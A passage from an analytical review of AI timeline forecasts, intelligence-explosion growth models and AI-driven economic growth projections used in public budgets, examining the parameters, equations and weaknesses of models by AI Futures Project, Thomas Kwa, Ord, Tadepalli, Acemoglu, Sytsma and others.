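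Eighteen months of new data have ruled out some of these. The top two rows were wrong because the best system's horizon in November 2026 was only about a working week, even at 50 percent reliability. METR's long-run trend has proved too slow. The remaining three still range from 2027 to never.

### The case for the least bad model

The forecasters thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty and made several changes, including putting a range on α and dropping an argument about shrinking release delays that, as titotal had shown, pointed towards slower growth. According to the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029.

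They denied that the model was bad. They argued that forecasters without a model have only intuition, and that intuition plus a model is better. They compared their work to war games about Taiwan, which can't predict a war but leave planners less surprised by one. They considered theirs the least bad model available, and thought publishing it let other people correct it or build a better one.

The last argument is convincing, since the public code let outsiders find the errors within months. But it is a reason to publish the model, not to rely on its dates. A median that moves 27 months after corrections is too unstable to trigger any policy. titotal advised making plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Such plans have to allow for superhuman coders arriving in 2027 or much later, so the two sides disagree less about how to prepare than about the model.

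### Three stages and a later date

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path from today's systems to superintelligence.

- **Coding.** The model extends METR's trend until it reaches an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Progress depends on computing power, human staff and the help that AI already gives.
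- **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary.
- **Self-improvement.** Fully automated research then improves AI further. Whether this runs away depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, depending on which version of the old one is compared. With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of partial automation. The old model had overstated this effect because it ignored diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated the speed-up from early systems. About a year each came from new parameter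 estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and an allowance for the computing power that experiments use. The forecasters said the changes to the model had moved their views more than new evidence had.

### Updates in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. METR's latest results had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so up to a third of his shift came from changing his mind about the threshold. Lifland guessed on the AI Futures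 Project's blog that, outside the explicit parameters, the largest remaining difference between their dates was "a pure vibes-level difference".

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the original story against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to 75 percent. This is an out-of-sample test, though the forecasters graded their own predictions. It supports the story's direction but shows that the story predicted faster progress than occurred.

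By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost confidence in time horizons as the main guide. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and people disagree about whether the trend is superexponential. They instead gave most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

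The simplest version of the uplift method has three parameters and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But if uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. Most of the uncertainty is about how much AI speeds up programmers today, which researchers can measure.

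Extrapolating time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. He described the three answers as independent, but the same people guessed the parameters for all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three extrapolations also used the same projections of computing power.

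### Eight parameters instead of 33

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a smaller model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He objected that the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was hard to understand and far too sensitive to one of them. This parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa left time horizons out and used two equations:

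S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f(t) = σ(v [ln(C·S) − ln E])

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power, L is human research staff and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half of the research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder.

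In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, so f rises along an S-curve as C·S, the *effective compute*, grows. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for f to rise from 50 to 73 percent, so a large 1/v means slow automation.

| Quantity | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in S, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
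| Automation slowness, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f, January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share of returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10 percent a year |
| C | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa called these values educated guesses, based on other timeline models and asking around. He sampled them at random and ran the simulation many times. The median date for 99 percent automation was late 2032, although the same note later gives mid-2032.

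A rough calculation without any feedback comes close to this. At the middle of the ranges, f starts at 0.375, and effective compute must grow by a factor of e^14.6 for f to reach 0.99. Software and computing power together grow 13-fold a year, or e^2.57, so f reaches 0.99 after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. The median date therefore comes mostly from v, the starting value of f and the assumed growth rates.

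Kwa's sensitivity analysis varied one parameter at a time. The difficulty exponent β and the slowness 1/v delayed the predicted date most, and the others had modest effects. Labour's share mattered little because labour and computing power both grow so fast. Even setting β to 0.9 delayed the date only to 2034, and 1/v had to exceed 3.6 to push it into 2036. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

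That conclusion is too strong for this kind of evidence. A sensitivity analysis covers only the equations and ranges the modeller chose, so it can't reveal an error in the S-curve itself or in a growth rate held fixed in every run. Kwa was more careful about the date. He put little weight on it and said he had spent only about 15 hours on the project.

He wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but he thought this was probably not feasible. The model's main effect is the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025. Running the second equation backwards from the middle of its ranges gives an f of about 2 percent in January 2022. That is plausible, but almost any S-curve starting near zero would pass the same test. One could use older data to check the growth of software and computing power, but the model takes those as inputs.

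### What agreement between the models is worth

When Kwa's model appeared, its median was close to Lifland's median of early 2032 for the Automated Coder, although Kwa was forecasting 99 percent automation of all AI research and Lifland was forecasting only the automation of coding. Kwa inferred that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. That inference is fair in a limited sense, because leaving out research taste and time horizons didn't change the general picture.

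The two models' agreement is weak evidence that the date is right, because Kwa based his model on the larger one. Both combine labour and computing power to produce better software, both make automation a logistic function of effective compute, and Kwa's projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the larger model's. If automation rises faster than a logistic curve allows, for example, both dates will be too late and the models will still agree.

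### How much AI speeds up the laboratories

Both models need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research, and estimates differ widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their work about fourfold on average, while a METR experiment with software developers found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its own figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR also distrusts surveys. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) pointed to the small sample, coarse questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

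In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on about 2, said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

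AI can take over a good deal of a laboratory's work without speeding up its research by much. In Kwa's equations, with parameter values in the middle of his ranges, AI that did a quarter of all research tasks would speed up software research by only about 6 percent, because labour accounts for less than a quarter of the returns.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is a hard test for both models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

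Kwa's model has the same problem. With the middle values of its ranges, f reaches about 0.54 by October 2026, and research runs about 1.2 times as fast as it would without AI. The model produces a speed-up of 1.7 only with the fastest value from each of three ranges. Even then, the 1.7 applies just to software research, which supplies less than two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is nearer 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's part of it is about 1.2 and Kwa's middle values fit well.

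Lifland and colleagues responded by discarding every simulated future that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7. The remaining simulations gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect that milestone in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

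The filtering assumes that the equations are right and only the parameters were wrong. It also relies on the few simulations at the extreme edge of the forecasters' guesses, where they had the least reason to think hard about each value. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

They nevertheless call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier development. They name METR's report as the biggest influence on their new dates, so their recommendation depends more on one uncertain measurement than on the 33-parameter model.

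Anthropic has already built such a measurement into its safety policy. The policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with Anthropic having crossed the threshold or not.

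## Models of an intelligence explosion: a conclusion that turns on one exponent

If AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the pace could stay at the new level, fall back, or keep rising as better AI does more of the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the last possibility an "intelligence explosion". Most recent models cover a software-only version, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and all the progress comes from better algorithms. Unlike the AI Futures Project's forecasting models, which give dates, these models mostly give a yes or no answer to whether an explosion happens, depending on whether one exponent is larger than another.

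### The equation and its threshold

The standard equation comes from Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how researchers have adapted it to AI:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research one unit of computing power can do. L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, while below 1 it less than doubles because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β reflects how quickly easy ideas run out. With a fixed human staff, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so growth keeps slowing.

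Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power available, C, times the efficiency of the software, so L = C·A. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If λ equals β, the exponent on A is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, software still improves, but at a falling percentage rate. If λ is larger, the percentage rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at time 1/((λ − β)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Researchers take the result as a sign that progress would become very fast before something outside the equation stopped it.

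Economists usually write the threshold as a ratio, λ/β > 1, and call the ratio the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the ratio is below 1, each round of improvement adds less research effort than the next round requires.

### What steady growth leaves open

If software efficiency has grown at a constant rate g_A while research labour grew at a constant rate g_L, the term L^λ · A^(−β) must have stayed constant. That requires λg_L = βg_A, so

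λ/β = g_A / g_L

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method because it needs only two growth rates. Steady growth can reveal only the ratio of the two exponents, since doubling both leaves the ratio and the historical curve unchanged. The exponents are therefore not structurally identifiable from such data, but the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them.

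A calculation by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, shows how much this matters. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged published estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, research after full automation becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Repeating the calculation with other exponents that have the same ratio gives very different times:

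| λ | β | Ratio λ/β | Difference λ − β | Time to a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.39 | 0.19 | 32 months |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.10 | 62 months |

Steady past growth fits all four rows equally well. The usual version of the model rules out the first row, because λ above 1 means doubling researchers more than doubles progress. The estimates behind that row come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which calls such a value unrealistic. Ho and Whitfill say the data are too thin to estimate the separate exponents well, but hope the ratio is still about right. The year-and-a-half figure therefore rests on the part of their work they trusted least. Chan and colleagues do present the figure as conditional on the ratio holding and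 no other bottleneck appearing.

Data that depart from steady growth could in principle separate the exponents. Erdil and colleagues calculate that an analyst needs at least four measurements of A because the equation has three unknown constants, and more if the noise is complicated. As a basic test, they suggest that any measure of research input should fit better than assuming research effort has no effect (λ = 0), but often none of the available measures does.

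### Estimates on both sides of one

The published ratios fall on both sides of the threshold. The ranges below are 90 or 95 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Field | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Leading AI laboratories | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

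Chess has by far the best data. The open-source engine Stockfish has had frequent updates since 2013, and researchers can measure how much less computing each version needs to play equally well. Chess programming is very different from training language models, but *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, still bases its central value for returns to software research on the Stockfish work. It takes a λ of about 0.4 from that work and multiplies it by 0.35 to convert money into labour, which gives 0.14.

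For language models, the ratio depends on what counts as research input. Ho and Whitfill got 1.89 by counting published papers. They also measured input by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. In continuous annual rates, where 0.69 is one doubling a year, software efficiency grew at about 1.1, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight makes combined input grow at 1.15, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a ratio of 0.96. Neither measure is right, because ideas move between fields and institutions. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, and the laboratories borrow from universities. University research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the ratio again.

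The most recent estimate comes from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability*, published in October 2026. He divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by growth in research staff of 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that run from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest alone would give a ratio of 0.1, and the highest alone would give 1.36.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. In his model, an explosion requires two things at once. Efficiency must rise fast enough, as before, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough, or those tasks will limit progress. The second condition looks easier to meet, with a central value of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, though its interval starts at 0.60. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of his simulations.

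Chan and colleagues point out an upward bias in most of these numbers. Computing power and software improved together, and some software advances pay off only at large scale, so part of what looks like returns to research may be returns to more computing power. The true ratio would be lower with chips held fixed, as a software-only explosion assumes. Other omissions bias the estimates downward. For example, most leave out the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run.

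### Whether labour can replace computing power

The standard equation leaves out experiments. AI research uses computing power to test ideas, and a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it. How much this shortage matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing computing power, for instance through better-designed small experiments. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

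Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how this changes the threshold. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, it requires (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research. With γ at two-thirds, all of Ho and Whitfill's ratios fall by a factor of three, so even 1.89 becomes 0.63. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

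They estimated σ by measuring how much more computing power per employee a company uses when wages rise relative to the price of computing. The data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first version gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means labour replaces computing power easily. The second version counts how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company can run, on the view that small tests are a poor guide to large systems. It gave −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

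Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, though that number is one of the two inputs whose substitution the second version is meant to measure. In the first version, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the change moves σ from above the threshold to below it.

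Companies have changed the amount of computing per researcher by orders of magnitude without research stalling, which is some evidence that raw computing power doesn't put a hard limit on research. This is weaker evidence about frontier-sized experiments, whose cost has risen as models have grown. Even if σ is below 1, progress could still be fast. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson gives an example equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast, a finite speedup but one large enough to concern a government.

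### Growth that is faster than exponential and never explodes

All of these thresholds assume that the rate of progress is a power of A. Ord asks what happens if it isn't. His main example is

dA/dt = k · A · log A

Here the percentage growth rate is k · log A, which rises without limit as A grows. A therefore eventually overtakes every exponential, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from today's level to infinity. That integral is infinite when f(A) is proportional to A log A, but finite when f(A) is proportional to A raised to any power above 1.

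The equation would follow if A measured the number of AI researchers and they learned from one another, so that each one's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Ord grants that this is a narrow case, and that the equation would no longer hold if new ideas became even slightly harder to find.

The two equations can be very hard to tell apart while the difference matters. Near any given level of A, A log A behaves like a power of A with exponent 1 + 1/ln A. At A = 13 that exponent is 1.39, the same as in Chan and colleagues' example. The table shows how many times faster than at the start each process is growing, if both start at A = 13 and take 4.5 months to double for the first time.

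| Months | Power law, exponent 1.39 | A log A |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 18 | 19 | 2.6 |
| 24 | already infinite, at month 19 | 3.6 |

After six months, the growth rates under the two equations differ by about 6 percent, far less than the uncertainty in any existing measure of AI software. But a tenfold speed-up takes 17 months under one equation and 43 months under the other.

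### The time one round takes

Ord thinks a different omission matters more. The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain took effect immediately. In practice, AI researchers must find an improvement, build it into a system and start using that system before it can help find the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

If every cycle takes three months, only eight fit into two years, and eight finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each gain is. To reach infinity by some date, the process needs infinitely many cycles before that date, so the cycle times must shrink towards zero fast enough to add up to a finite sum. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many fit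 into four years. If the nth cycle instead took 1/n years, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no explosion. Ord proves that adding the same amount in every cycle is enough for an explosion if the cycles shorten fast enough.

He considers it very unlikely that they could shorten indefinitely. Designing a new chip-making process takes decades, and a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth about two weeks. The length of a training run doesn't rule out their path, because one run might deliver several doublings and developers can improve a model without retraining it, but most of the gains would have to come from the quick parts of the cycle. If generation time has a minimum and each cycle brings the same percentage gain, growth speeds up for a while and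 then settles into a faster exponential.

### Reading the exponent from logged data

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a way around the missing evidence. Laboratories and regulators would track a capability index I and plot the logarithm of its rate of improvement against the logarithm of its level. They would treat a slope persistently above 1 as a warning of a runaway, and a slope at or below 1, with limited resources, as certifying safety. The paper presents this as a test that operators can run on data they already log, with no simulation.

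The test does not work when growth is steady. In the standard equation, the measured slope is 1 − β + λ(g_L/g_A). When labour and efficiency both grow steadily, g_L/g_A equals β/λ, so the slope is 1 whatever the exponents are. Values of 0.5 and 2 for λ/β therefore produce the same slope, although after full automation the first leads to a slowdown and the second to an explosion. If a company hires faster, the slope rises above 1 even without any feedback from AI.

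Jafari and colleagues give computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency separate exponents. Estimating those exponents separately requires the three quantities to move separately, but so far they have mostly risen together. If computing power grows steadily at 1.3 a year and software efficiency at 1.1, the data determine only the sum 1.3α + 1.1γ, where α is the exponent on computing power and γ the exponent on efficiency. The pairs (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.19) both give about 1.25. Their rule allows a runaway only if α + γ exceeds 1, so a runaway is possible under the first pair but not the second.

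They also state, wrongly, that the slope doesn't depend on how the index is scaled. An index that reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years has a slope of 1. Adding 10 to every reading raises the slope over the first steps to about 8, because the gains are the same but the percentage changes in the index are smaller. Taking logarithms of the original readings instead gives an index that rises by a constant amount each year, so the slope is 0. Ord notes that ordinary chess ratings are already logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, which is why one researcher can call progress in computer chess linear and another can call it exponential. Taking logarithms doesn't change whether a quantity eventually reaches infinity, but that depends on the whole future curve. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the curve's shape, local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor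 rule one out.

### Preparing, measuring and predicting

A government can prepare for a fast scenario without settling any of this. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds the evidence on returns to software research inconclusive and recommends preparing because an explosion remains plausible. That is a sound use of the model, since preparing requires only that an explosion be possible. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, similarly recommends watching for early signs and having technical safeguards in place before AI research is automated. Ord's argument strengthens the case for preparation in one respect, because progress could be very fast without an explosion in the mathematical sense. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then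 stayed constant, each year would bring what had been a decade of progress.

The models also help researchers decide what to measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help separate the inputs. Ord suggests that laboratories report their generation times. Ho and Whitfill would randomly assign different computing budgets to researchers and measure how much software progress each budget produces. This would separate the effects of inputs that are linked in the historical record, though testing at the scale of the largest models would cost as much as training one.

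A probability taken from these equations is much weaker evidence. Tadepalli's simulations draw parameters from ranges he chose to span the published estimates. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the draws, but he warns that this is not the probability of one. The share is 0 percent among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same kind of simulation with broad assumed parameter ranges, so its results also depend on the limits of those ranges.

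Tadepalli draws one quantitative conclusion for policy. A cap that kept the efficiency ratio at or below 1 would prevent an explosion in his model. At his central estimate, this means lowering the ratio by about 6 percent, but the required cut ranges from zero at the bottom of his interval to 60 percent at the top.

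## AI growth projections in public budgets

To prepare its next budget, a finance ministry needs an estimate of how much AI will add to national income each year, because tax receipts rise with income. It seldom needs to know whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Published estimates of AI's contribution range from about 0.1 to almost 4 percentage points a year.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

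The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. He wanted the gain in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and he calculated it with one multiplication:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

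If AI makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper, and bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of the economy's costs, the economy can produce the same output for 0.4 percent less.

Acemoglu took his inputs from earlier research. About 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by value, were exposed to AI, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Trials of early AI assistants suggested a saving of 27 percent on labour. Labour made up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the overall cost saving was about 14.4 percent. The productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent over ten years, roughly 0.07 of a point a year. He lowered it to 0.53 percent because AI helps less with tasks that have no clear right answer. Higher productivity also attracts investment, which raises output further. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma,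 2025), a RAND report, gives Acemoglu's estimate as 0.10 to 0.16 of a point of growth a year.

These inputs are now out of date. The exposure ratings described systems like GPT-4, whose time horizon was about four minutes, while the best systems today finish tasks that take a person a working week. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from writing and customer-service work.

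Newer inputs would raise the estimate, but only to a limit. If AI did every task on Acemoglu's list and cut the labour cost to zero, the gain would be about 10.6 percent, or one point a year for a decade. Growth would then fall back to its old rate, because the formula gives a one-time gain. The formula does not include time, so the ten years are a separate assumption about how fast companies adopt AI. It also has no term for AI that keeps improving, for new products, or for faster research.

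### Two models with feedback

Epoch AI's *GATE* adds change over time and feedback between automation and investment. Investment buys chips, factories and research, which build up a stock of effective compute. That stock determines which labour tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Epoch AI calls *GATE* an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics.

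Users of GATE can change how easily AI replaces people, the returns to research, how much it costs to expand quickly, and how much effective compute full automation would take. This makes it useful for finding out what someone must believe to expect very fast growth. It is a poor basis for a budget, partly because it assumes that a benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise consumption over time and, in the basic version, foresees the results. The model therefore gives the best path for a given set of assumptions, and real companies and voters may take another. It also leaves out all productivity growth that does not come from AI, and assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good.

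Sytsma's model compares economic growth in two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do the work themselves, and companies can copy them. Sytsma drew the parameters at random from ranges based on existing research and simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045. In these simulations, Agent World grew faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6.

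Two parameters explain most of the variation in the gap between Agent World and Tool World: the conversion rate from computing power to AI agents and the share of income spent on computing power. Together they determine how many agents exist. When agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, Agent World's advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045. When agents are inefficient and short of computing power, Tool World can grow faster, as it did in about 2 percent of the simulations.

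The report variously puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three, 3.6 and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. A gap in annual growth of 3.8 percentage points over twenty years would make it only about 2.1 times as large, and a gap of 2.6 points about 1.7 times. The reported ratios are probably higher because they are averages over simulations, and a few runs with explosive growth, some with an economy several orders of magnitude larger, raise the average a lot. The median better represents the typical result.

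Sytsma says that the two worlds are boundary cases, not predictions, and that Agent World assumes AI is safe and successfully deployed. He also calculates that giving up agents would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. That is a fair way to state the cost of caution, provided that anyone who quotes it also mentions the assumption that AI is already safe.

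### The spread on one scale

Several other figures belong beside these.

- The baseline that CBO (2026), the US Congressional Budget Office, published in February includes a small gain from AI.
- The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in September 2025 that AI would raise output by about 1.5 percent by 2035.
- The Budget Lab at Yale modelled productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year against 1.8 percent over the last decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Yale derived the 2.5 percent from a survey in which economists, technologists and others forecast AI's effects.
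- Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, chose round numbers for scenarios and attached no probabilities to them.
- Anthropic's estimate, the subject of PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, is about 1.8 points a year.

The last column of the table shows how much larger the economy would be if the extra growth lasted ten years.

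| Projection | Date | Extra growth, points a year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 0.10 to 0.16 | +1.0 to 1.6% |
| CBO baseline | February 2026 | 0.1 | +1% |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | 0.15 | +1.5% |
| Sytsma, Tool World | 2025 | 0.2 | +2% |
| Dynan and colleagues, milder scenarios | July 2026 | 0.5 | +5% |
| Yale Budget Lab scenario | May 2026 | 0.7 | +7% |
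| Dynan and colleagues, most severe scenario | July 2026 | 1.0 | +10% |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | 1.8 | +20% |
| Sytsma, Agent World over Tool World | 2025 | 2.6 (median), 3.8 (mean) | +29%, +45% |

The rows mix output, labour productivity and TFP, but the differences among those measures are small beside a spread of almost fortyfold.

Much of the spread comes from inputs. Anthropic, like Acemoglu, multiplied the saving on each task by the task's weight in the economy, but its answer was more than ten times his. It based the time savings on its own model's estimates of how long people would have needed for tasks in real conversations, and it assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within a decade. The same formula can therefore give 0.1 or 1.8, depending on the assumed savings and adoption.

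Model structure matters most for the largest figures, which are in the last row of the table. Sytsma's Tool World and Agent World differ mainly in whether AI counts as a worker, and that change raises the average gain from 0.2 points to about 4 points. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate approach, letting AI both raise productivity directly and speed up the innovation that later productivity depends on.

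The line between structure and inputs is not always clear, because a single parameter can change the kind of growth a model produces. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a standard equation for output:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is capital, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive each one is. The parameter ρ measures how easily capital replaces labour. If AK and BL both start at 1 and capital becomes a hundred times more effective, output nearly doubles when ρ is −1, because labour is still scarce, and grows thirtyfold when ρ is 0.5. Capital accumulation alone can sustain growth in output per person if ρ is above zero, but not if it is below. Trammell and Korinek note that past estimates put ρ well below zero. Those estimates come from an economy in which machines could not do most human work, so they are weak evidence about whether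 AI will change the value.

### A tenth of a point in the US baseline

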